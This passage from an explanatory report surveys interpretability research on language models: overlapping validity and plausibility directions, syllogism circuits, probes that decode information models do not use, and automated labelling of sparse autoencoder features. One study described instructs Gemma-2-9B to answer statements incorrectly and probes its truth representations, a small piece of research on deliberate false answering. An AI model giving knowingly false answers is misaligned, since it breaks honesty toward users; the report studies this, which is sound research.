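They found a plausibility direction in the same way, using short statements such as "All evergreens are pines", which the model judged true or false. They then tried to reverse each answer by steering, adding the direction if the model had answered "invalid" or "false" and subtracting it otherwise. Each direction reversed nearly all the answers on its own task at late layers, but almost none at early layers.

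The validity and plausibility directions point partly the same way. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was about 0.53 to 0.64 in the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied most closely. That is an angle of 50 to 58 degrees, a large overlap given that two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. As a control, they compared the validity direction with directions for two other yes-or-no classifications, whether a request was harmless and whether one word named a broader category than another. These similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

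With this much overlap, moving the state along one direction can change the other judgment. Suppose validity lies along (1, 0) and plausibility along (0.6, 0.8), a similarity of 0.6. A model whose state is (−2, 0) answers "invalid" because the first number is negative. Adding five units of plausibility changes the state to (1, 4) and the answer to "valid", although the argument's form hasn't changed.

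The real models behaved this way. At some late layers, the plausibility direction reversed most judgments of validity, and the validity direction reversed most judgments of truth. This effect was clearly weaker only in the smallest Qwen3 model. Across models and prompts, the content effect also tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar. But an increase of 0.1 in similarity predicted an increase of only about 0.06 in the content effect, while answering without written reasoning added 0.19.

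Written reasoning did not reliably change the overlap either, so a smaller overlap can't explain the reduced bias. Plots of the activations suggest another explanation. After written reasoning, the states for "valid" and "invalid" lay farther apart, with fewer near the boundary. Plausibility could therefore shift the states as much as before but reverse fewer answers.

### What the "validity direction" stands for

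Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, because they wanted to study what the model "believes". The safest label for the direction is therefore "the model is about to call this argument valid". Its name suggests that it represents whether an argument is valid, but someone who read it that way would be wrong about 39 per cent of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

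Sorting the arguments by the model's answers may also have created some of the overlap. Calculating from the accuracies and the size of the test set, about 67 per cent of the arguments Qwen called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those it called invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would therefore leave some plausibility in the validity direction, even if the model represented the two properties separately. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the directions overlap about as much with written reasoning, when the answers depend much less on plausibility.

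Another possibility is that both directions partly represent something more general, such as "correct". The validity direction can't just be a signal for the word "valid", since it also changes "false" to "true". But the controls don't rule out a shared signal of approval, because calling a request harmless or a category broader doesn't endorse a claim. Comparing validity with another kind of correctness, such as grammaticality, would help.

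### Reducing the bias with one vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the two judgments. They subtracted the average activation on the truth task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.62 to 82.21 per cent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. Because the researchers chose a layer and multiplier that gave good results, a fresh test might show a smaller benefit.

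They see this as further evidence that overlap causes the bias, but the arithmetic suggests that something else is also involved. They added the same vector k to every state h. If the rest of the network simply multiplied the state by weights w, the score would become

w·(h + k) = w·h + w·k.

Every score would change by the same amount, w·k, so the gap between plausible and implausible arguments would stay the same. The vector must therefore have changed how later layers processed the state. Perhaps it made the states resemble those from the validity task, and later layers then gave plausibility less weight. If so, the vector worked by changing how the network used the two kinds of information rather than by separating their directions.

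### A circuit for completing syllogisms

On a rival account, the model has a mechanism that follows logical form, but other mechanisms can outweigh it. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) provide the main evidence in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 Medium unfinished syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it scored C above B.

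They found a circuit that starts with the wrong answer and corrects it. Some early attention heads favour B because it followed "A are" in the first premise. Others detect that B has occurred twice, and a head in the middle of the network then lowers B's score. Later heads copy C to the end. The process resembles the one GPT-2 small uses to choose between Mary and John.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of chosen attention heads with their averages. Disabling the circuit damaged performance whether the syllogisms used letters or words. The circuit by itself restored performance on syllogisms with letters, and it still did well on those with words when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." They conclude that heads carrying knowledge of the world "contaminate" the circuit.

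The result shows that other heads matter, but it is weaker evidence that they override the circuit. If they only counteracted it, disabling them should have made the valid ending more likely. Instead, the circuit did worse without them, so some of them must have been helping. Kim and colleagues have better evidence of interference from a test in which they changed only the first word, such as "pilots". Logically, this word does not affect whether "blond" should be more likely than "people". The change had no effect on average with letters, but with words it reduced the valid ending's lead by an average of 0.66, with wide variation.

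This study tested only valid arguments, so it can't show whether the circuit distinguishes them from invalid ones. A mechanism that suppresses repeated words would complete many valid syllogisms correctly without assessing them. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in Llama and the larger Pythia models, and a variant in Qwen. But the circuit they identified in GPT-2 was both necessary and sufficient for only five of the 15 valid forms tested, including the four that GPT-2 completed most accurately.

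### Signals the answer does not follow

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used probes and steering to study judgments of validity. They could decode validity and plausibility best at about the same depth, roughly three-quarters of the way through each model. Steering in one direction improved accuracy on valid arguments, and the opposite direction improved it on invalid ones. For two models, no fixed amount of steering helped.

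They then chose the steering direction separately for each argument, by comparing the model's activations with stored examples and predicting from the nearest ones whether the argument was valid. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.79 to 92.60 per cent. The activations must therefore have contained information about form that the model's own answers did not fully use, as the outvoting account predicts. But the stored examples were correctly labelled, so the method may have matched familiar forms and looked up their validity, which would not show that the model itself had determined it.

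Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to steer models by changing the activations for an ordinary syllogism into those for a version with letters. They scored six models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the bias, and the average rose from 58.1 to 97.0. They call the content effect "a failure of control", meaning that the models can follow form but subject matter interferes. However, the steered models did better on ordinary English syllogisms than the unsteered models did on the versions with letters, which removing the influence of subject matter can't explain. The added networks learned from examples sorted by validity, so they probably performed some of the logical reasoning.

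### Overlap or outvoting

The two accounts make different predictions about arguments that the model misjudges:

| Experiment | If validity and plausibility overlap | If separate mechanisms compete |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a validity signal before the answer forms | Plausibility has already distorted it | A correct signal is still there |
| Disable the components that carry plausibility | The validity signal changes too | The validity signal stays the same, and more answers are correct |

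The experiment closest to the first used mathematics instead of syllogisms. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The best model, Claude Fable 5, graded 83.4 per cent of these correctly, and GPT 5 only 51.6 per cent, although both could solve almost all of the problems. The bias therefore persists in strong models on this harder task, whereas on simple syllogisms Poddar and colleagues found a gap of less than two percentage points in the best models.

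Sun and colleagues then trained probes on the open model GPT-oss-20B. On solutions the model had graded correctly, a probe could distinguish sound from flawed reasoning with about 89 per cent accuracy. On flawed solutions the model had graded as sound, it did worse than chance. This is unsurprising, because the model's grade always matched the correct grade in the probe's training examples, so the probe could have learned to detect the model's grade. A second probe provides stronger evidence, because its training also included flawed solutions the model had graded as sound, and it still did little better than chance on them.

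This suggests that the model never formed a signal that the reasoning was flawed, or that the right answer overwrote it. Replacing the activations for the right answer with those for a wrong one reversed 55.6 per cent of the mistaken grades, so the answer influenced the judgment. A correct signal could still have existed at another position or in a form that a simple probe can't read.

Both accounts may be true of the same model at different stages. Separate mechanisms could respond to a syllogism's form and to its plausibility, and each could add its result to the residual stream. If those results lay along overlapping directions, a later layer that read one would also pick up the other. Unlike the pathways Claude uses for addition, which supply different parts of one answer, these mechanisms can support opposite answers to the same question.

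The evidence is compatible with this combination. Kim and colleagues found much of their circuit in the middle of the network and at the positions of particular words, while Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the overlap at late layers and at the last token. A better test would apply both methods to one model that judges valid and invalid arguments. If disabling the heads that carry plausibility corrected the model's mistakes and left an earlier signal about the argument's form unchanged, the late overlap would be where the two mechanisms meet, not where the model first confuses validity with plausibility.

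## Information that can be read from a model but is not used

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to deal with probes that merely memorise each word's label, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. If a probe scored 95 per cent on the real categories and 85 per cent on arbitrary ones, only the 10-point difference would be evidence that the activations represent the category. Two years later, Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed *amnesic probing* to test which information the model itself used. They identified the directions a probe relied on, removed them from the activations and measured how much worse the model performed. They found that a property could be easy to decode without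 being important to the task.

### The features a truth probe weighs most

A direction may matter to a model even if most of its component features do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave it statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

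They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break the probe's reading into parts:

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Here h is the activation vector, w holds the probe's weights, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. One list ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, the weight the probe gives them. Another ranked them by how much a tiny change in each feature's activity would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, and the rank correlation between the lists was 0.10. The expected overlap by chance is less than one feature, so the lists are related, but only weakly.

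To find out which features affected the answers, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted fᵢdᵢ for each feature in a chosen set and let the model continue. Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing sets of matching size, made up of features that were high only on the probe's list, changed about 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed 1 per cent. The difference was smaller when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing features high on both lists then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

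The intervention might also change answers by damaging the model so badly that it produces nonsense. Tiwari and colleagues ran a *coherence check* and found that every response was still "True" or "False". The amount a set of features removed also did not explain how effective it was. Sixteen shared features made up 5.7 per cent of the activation vector's length, while the 16 features with the largest probe weights made up 13.9 per cent and changed fewer answers.

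The coherence check would not detect a model that had merely become more inclined to say "False", and something like this happened. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so it had more of those answers to change, but they also changed at a higher rate, 12 per cent against 4 per cent. The model's accuracy was already only 40 per cent because it had been instructed to answer incorrectly. Removing the features lowered it to 33 per cent, so the model did not become more honest.

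The table compares sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading, allowing for activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of a tiny change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The top row makes the study weaker evidence for a gap between decoding and use than its title suggests. A feature with a weight of 5 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.5 to the probe's reading, while one with a weight of 1 and an activity of 4 adds 4. Ranking them by weight alone puts them in the wrong order. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the features that contributed most to the probe's reading also had the largest effect on the answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent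 of answers, so the model does use some of what this probe detects. The study instead shows that one cannot tell which features matter from the probe's weights alone.

### A map of social groups that hardly affects the answers

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, asking a model to answer as, say, a Democrat aged 30 to 49 would. The answers tend to vary too little between groups. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, investigated whether Mistral-7B lacks information about how the groups differ or has it but doesn't use it.

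Robbani took 169 groups, each defined by two attributes such as age and party, from Pew Research Center surveys. For every pair of groups defined by the same two attributes, Robbani measured two distances. The first was between the groups' real answers, meaning how far one group's answers would have to move along the response scale to match the other's. The second was between the model's activations for the two groups, based on the angle between those activations. If the model arranges the groups by how similar their opinions are, pairs that are far apart on one measure should be far apart on the other.

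Robbani compared the two measures at 1,089 places in the network, including every attention head. With so many places, the best one could match well by chance, and when Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still sometimes reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46. To correct for this, Robbani chose the head using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, and the correlation was as high as 0.63. Similar wording could also produce a match, since "30–49" resembles "50–64" more than "Hindu", so Robbani controlled for the similarity of the words. One head in layer 11 still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six combinations of attributes.

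The model's answers hardly differed between groups, although an observer who knew about this map would expect them to differ roughly as people's do. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the predicted answers about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, on a distance scale where the total error was about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, while the model's answers for the two groups differed by 1.7 points.

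Robbani then used patching to look for a pathway from the identity to the answer. This meant replacing the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, at the words that gave the identity, with those from a prompt about another group. The table shows the results for layer 11, which Robbani had singled out before testing every layer. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if patching made no difference. Because there are 12 tests in the family, it has to be below about 0.004 for the result to be significant.

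| Attributes that define the groups | Corrected match between map and survey | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The only clear effect was for race and ideology, where the map is poor. Six combinations are too few to establish how accuracy and use are related in general, but the table does not support the idea that the model relies most on its best maps. Patching only the head with the good map never reliably moved the answers towards the new group's. For race and religion, it moved them away in all 12 pairs of groups.

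A simpler explanation for the map's small influence is that it may contain little that would help with a single question, even if the rest of the network were well connected to it. The map's accuracy is an average over hundreds of questions, but the model answers them one at a time. Robbani trained a probe on the layer 11 head to predict each group's answers. The probe's predictions were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey than the model's own, but it could barely rank the groups on any particular question (the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.07), and the model's own answers did at least as well. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question, regardless of which group was being asked about, gave better predictions than the probe.

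### Losses on paper and losses in cash

Gamblers tend to take more risk while they are losing and less once they have settled their losses, a pattern economists call the *realisation effect*. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, first looked for it in the answers of 25 language models. Wording affected the models' bets, but not in the human pattern; for instance, settled losses made the bets larger.

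They then took the average activation at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B for settled gains and losses and subtracted the average for open ones. The resulting direction worked well as a probe. In 91 per cent of 756 new pairs of prompts, the settled version lay farther along it than the open version. The figure was 81 per cent for pairs that asked the model to place a bet or choose an investment.

If this signal controlled risk-taking, steering it one way should raise bets and steering it the other way should lower them. But when Walsh and Barkett steered towards "settled", the average bet rose by about 7 Swiss francs on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and when they steered equally hard towards "open", it rose by about 12. The median change was zero both times. The signal's natural variation didn't predict the bets either. Within matched pairs, the difference in the signal had a correlation of only 0.07 with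 the difference in bets.

The model may not have used the information even when asked for it directly. When Walsh and Barkett asked it to classify each situation as settled or open, it was right 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, because it nearly always chose "open". Some of these prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice, so the result needs confirming.

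### A taxi model with an accurate map

In the cases so far, researchers found information in a model and then had trouble finding its effects. The behaviour of a model trained on taxi routes at first suggested that the information was missing.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on sequences of turns through Manhattan, without giving them a map. Each sequence began with the start and the destination. The best model was trained on random routes, and almost all of its next turns were legal. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations, but in the model they did so only about half the time. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. A map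 reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's errors, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had not learned a coherent map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy from layer 18 that the taxi was there. To test whether the model used this information, they "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its true intersection and adding the direction for an intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, the model's next move was the one that would reach the destination from the new intersection. When they used directions for random intersections instead, this happened in 8 per cent.

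The activations also represented the streets. A probe could identify the next intersection from the current state and a legal move 89 per cent of the time. A separate signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, gave the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

The model's mistakes came from losing track of where the taxi was. The model has directions for about 4,500 intersections, but 90 per cent of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. On average, each is about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. Suppose the taxi is at intersection A, whose nearest neighbour in this sense is B, and the signal for A has a strength of 10. The signal for B is then 10 × cos 48° ≈ 6.7. If a disturbance adds 2 to B, A is still stronger. But if the signal for A is only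 5, B starts at 3.3, and the same disturbance raises it to 5.3, so the model chooses a move that suits B.

This is often harmless, because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar directions. It causes errors mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The signal for its position is especially weak then, and such states are about 50 times as common in the test as in training. These errors are not random, which may be why the random errors in the earlier comparison distorted the map much less.

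As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. On a test that kept forcing the taxi off its route, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so losing its place is probably not the model's only difficulty. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning that the model copes badly with detours still holds. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the benchmark to use trips that require planning no further ahead than the training trips did, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for faults in the map.

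Vafa and colleagues were closer to the truth about two other models, trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13 and 17 per cent of the intersections from these models. Yet the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. Judging the maps by performance would therefore have been misleading, since a model with a poor map did well on ordinary trips and one with a good map did badly on hard trips.

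To predict the random-route model's illegal moves, an observer would need to know how its position signals overlap and when they weaken. The accuracy of its map would not show this, because a model can have an accurate map and still fail to track its position on it.

### Was it the wrong direction?

A failure to steer a model shows that it doesn't use a piece of information only if the researchers changed its activations along the right direction. The taxi model shows how easily they can choose the wrong one. Teleporting worked in 93 per cent of scenes when Beckmann and colleagues used differences between average activations, but in 59 per cent at best when they used the weights of a probe trained on the same states. They could also read the position best at layer 18 but change it best at layer 11.

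Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared three ways of finding directions for facts such as "Paris is part of France". They tried, for example, to make the model prefer Germany by subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three methods succeeded 16, 35 and 56 per cent of the time, while random directions almost never did. Anyone who tried only the weakest method would have greatly underestimated what the model used. In the larger Qwen3 14B, even the best method changed the model's answer about the group an organism belongs to only 12 per cent of the time, though it identified the group 80 per cent of the time.

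They also found that directions learned in one domain, such as places, often decoded relations in another, such as people, but were much less effective for steering there. Walsh and Barkett built their direction from stories about budgets, reimbursements, academic matters and casinos, and used it to steer bets and investments. The direction may capture what these stories share without being the signal that matters for a bet. They tried only one layer, and steering along a similar direction barely changed the answers when they asked directly about open and settled outcomes. They argue that weak steering can't explain the result, because even a weak push should have had the opposite effect when reversed. But a push too weak to change most bets one way would also be too weak to change them the other way. Their study therefore does not rule out the possibility that they used the wrong direction.

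The objection is weaker against the other two studies. Removing the truth probe's direction changed the model's answers, so that direction affected its behaviour. The main result of the identity study does not depend on a direction, because Robbani changed the prompt instead.

### Did another route make up for the change?

A component can be in use even if the output survives its removal, as the backup heads in GPT-2 showed. The taxi model can recover in a similar way because it computes its position partly from its estimates at several recent moves, which can correct an error. An experimenter who disturbed only the latest estimate might see the model recover and conclude that it had never used that estimate.

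Walsh and Barkett's steering is open to this objection because they changed only the last token. Later attention heads could still have read the earlier words that described the loss as open or settled. Robbani's patches changed one layer at a time, so the other layers could still have carried the original identity. Finding no effect for education or income, for example, therefore doesn't show that the model has no pathway for them.

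Compensation can't explain why replacing the identity in the prompt had so little effect, because that change reaches every pathway. It also probably doesn't explain the truth-probe results. Tiwari and colleagues removed every set of features at the same layer and token, so other parts of the network would have had to compensate much better for the loss of probe-only features than for the loss of shared ones. That is possible, but they have no evidence of it.

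### Was the task unsuitable?

A model may also use information in ways that a particular task doesn't reveal. About a quarter of the steered bets could not be compared with unsteered ones, often because the response did not contain exactly two numbers. The models Walsh and Barkett surveyed did not show the human effect, so Gemma's bets may have had no such tendency for the signal to control. Robbani measured the probabilities of the answer letters, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. A version of Mistral trained to follow instructions gave a similar result, a change of 3.9 per cent of the total error, but it was tested in the same answer format.

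In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) tested this objection more thoroughly with engineering drawings. They described lines, circles and other shapes as text and asked eight language models how two of the shapes were related, such as whether they were parallel or tangent. Guessing among the eight possible answers would score 0.125, and a perfect score was 1. Probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

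The format accounted for some of this gap. When Liang and colleagues corrected for each model's bias toward particular answers, the scores rose to between 0.14 and 0.38. Showing one model four worked examples raised its score from 0.09 to 0.14. Most of the gap remained, so bias toward certain words and unfamiliarity with the task do not fully explain it.

Part of the probes' success came from the drawings themselves, because the shapes' coordinates largely determine how the shapes are related. Probes scored between 0.48 and 0.55 even on untrained networks with random weights, and training added about 0.2. Walsh and Barkett did not run this control, so the direction they found may partly reflect the different wording of open and settled outcomes.

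Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models, adjusting their weights slightly with 400 labelled examples. The models' scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.14 to between 0.64 and 0.70, close to the original probes' scores. A separate program trained on the same 400 examples, but given only the shapes' coordinates, scored at most 0.48. This suggests that the fine-tuned models drew on something they had already learned, much as one of Stich's speakers might if she gained a connection between her grammar and her reasoning. But fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, so it may have altered the information as well as enabling the models to use it.

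## Automatically written labels for internal features

To train a probe, researchers first choose a property and then look for it in the network. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands or millions of unlabelled features. These are too many to study by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels.

### From activating texts to a label

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the methods in use. The standard procedure has three steps:

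1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Show some of these passages to a second language model, the *explainer*, and ask what the activating words have in common.
3. Score the explainer's description, usually with the help of another model.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two common versions of the second step. In one, the explainer receives five passages as lists of tokens, each token paired with a number for the feature's activity, and completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". In the other, it receives 20 passages with the activating tokens marked. Both versions show the explainer what activates the feature, but not what that activity leads to.

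The method became popular in 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. To score a label, they had a model use it to predict the neuron's activity token by token, without access to the real values. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent, scored 0.8 or more.

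Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested these labels by checking whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and no others, and whether changing its activity had the effects one would expect from the label. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect. One cause is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were meant to remove this cause, but researchers mostly kept the same labelling procedure.

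### Four scores

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced scores that several recent studies use. Three of these scores test what activates a feature, and one tests what the feature does.

*Clarity* asks whether someone could use the label to write texts that activate the feature. An evaluator model writes such texts, and researchers compare the feature's activity on them with its activity on random texts. If P is the share of pairs in which the written text produces the higher activity, then

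clarity = |2P − 1|.

The score is 1 if every written text beats every random one, and 0 if the written texts do no better than chance.

*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to naturally occurring texts. The evaluator sorts the texts into those that clearly fit the label and those that clearly don't, and discards the rest.

*Purity* measures whether the feature responds most strongly to texts that fit the label. Researchers rank the natural texts by how strongly the feature responds to them, strongest first. At each text that fits the label, they calculate the share of texts up to and including that one that fit, and then they average these shares.

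*Faithfulness* tests the output. Researchers let the model continue random passages while they set the feature to zero or to various other strengths, and the evaluator judges how often the labelled concept appears. If R₀ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is at zero, and R is the highest share at any strength, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀),

or 0 if this is negative.

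Responsiveness and purity can differ a great deal. Suppose a feature labelled "sailing" responds most strongly to two texts about tax, moderately to four texts about sailing, and not at all to 98 other texts. When each sailing text is compared with each non-sailing text, the feature responds more strongly to the sailing text in 98 per cent of cases, so responsiveness is 0.96. But purity is only (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 + 4/6) / 4 ≈ 0.53, because the two tax texts rank above all the sailing texts.

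### A feature for weekdays

Suppose an explainer has labelled a feature "names of weekdays". The numbers in the table are invented.

| Score | Result of the test | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written to fit the label: 9, 8, 7, 6, 2. Random texts: 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 × 24/25 − 1 = 0.92 |
| Responsiveness | Natural texts with weekdays: 10, 8, 7, 5. Without: 6, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 × 23/24 − 1 ≈ 0.92 |
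| Purity | The same natural texts, ranked by activity | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.95 |
| Faithfulness | Weekdays appear in 1 of 50 continuations with the feature at zero, and in 2 of 50 at the best strength | (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.02 |

The label scores very well on the first three measures and very poorly on the last. When researchers boost this feature, the model writes "morning", "afternoon" and "night" rather than writing about Tuesdays, because later layers use the feature to predict the word that comes after a weekday. In Sejnowski and Lehky's terms, the label describes the feature's receptive field but not its projective field.

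The label "times of day" would reverse the result. Boosting the feature would produce plenty of text that fits the label, but a sentence such as "She slept all afternoon" would not activate the feature, so clarity would be low.

The faithfulness score tests only whether the model mentions the concept more often, so a label can score low and still be faithful in this report's sense, meaning that it correctly says what the state does. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't properly measure features that suppress a concept, and that they did not check whether the boosted text still made sense. Taking the best result across several strengths also favours the label slightly, since one extra weekday in 50 continuations could easily be luck.

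### How real labels score

Puri and colleagues compared ways of labelling sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts such labels.

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues' own, from activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
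| Words the feature promotes in the output | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The scores of 0.57 and 0.21 aren't directly comparable. A clarity of 0.57 means that texts written to fit the label win about 79 per cent of their comparisons, while a faithfulness of 0.21 means that boosting the feature adds the concept to about a fifth of the continuations that would otherwise lack it. Comparisons within a column are safer. Better labels from activating texts raised the first three scores but left faithfulness unchanged. Similarly, replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer with the stronger GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61, but faithfulness stayed at 0.17. The explainer wasn't shown the effects of boosting the feature, so it couldn't describe them.

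Individual neurons scored much worse on faithfulness, at about 0.01, although their clarity was 0.67. All four scores were lower with a dictionary of 65,000 features than with one of 16,000, perhaps because finer distinctions are harder to put into words.

### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave the explainer different evidence in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One of their methods applies the model's final step, which scores the possible next tokens, directly to the feature's direction. The other boosts the feature and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases the explainer describes the resulting list of tokens.

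Each label went through two tests, one of what activates the feature and one of how the feature affects output. For the input test, a model used the label to write five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group produced higher average activity. For the output test, a judge read three sets of texts, each written while a different feature was boosted, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

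Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature was active on sentences about competition in business and promoted words about war. A reader would need both labels to expect "trade war" or "bidding war".

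Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, they described different aspects that made sense together; for another 23 per cent, the output label was a broader version of the input label; and for 13 per cent, the labels had no clear relation. The researchers considered only labels that had passed both tests, so mismatches may well be more common among features in general.

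Researchers can even use a feature's output to find what activates it. Some features appear "dead" because no text in the researchers' collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output tokens to write new prompts for 1,850 of these, and activated 62 per cent of those in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token.

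### Choosing features to steer with

The difference matters most to someone who picks a feature by its label and boosts it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compare two features in Gemma 2. The first was active on the word "primary", and the tokens closest to its direction were also forms of "primary". Boosting it slightly did not change a story that began "She saw a", and boosting it hard made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The second feature, in a later layer, had "hair" as its closest token but was not active on that word. Boosting it by the right amount made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

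Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The input score measured how well the feature's closest tokens matched the tokens that activated it, and the output score measured how much boosting the feature promoted its closest tokens. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A label based on what activates a feature is therefore a poor guide to steering, partly because of the feature's position in the network. Many layers separate an early feature from the output, and any of them may use it for something else.

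When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, steering on a standard benchmark improved two to three times over published results for sparse autoencoders. Part of this gain came from differences in the test, because their unselected features also beat the published results. Selection itself raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher, at about 1.07. The improved averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the selection, so the results show that the output score can find good features for steering, but not that every concept has one.

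Correlation with the desired behaviour isn't a sufficient guide either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores misses others that would help.

### More exact labels, and labels for several models

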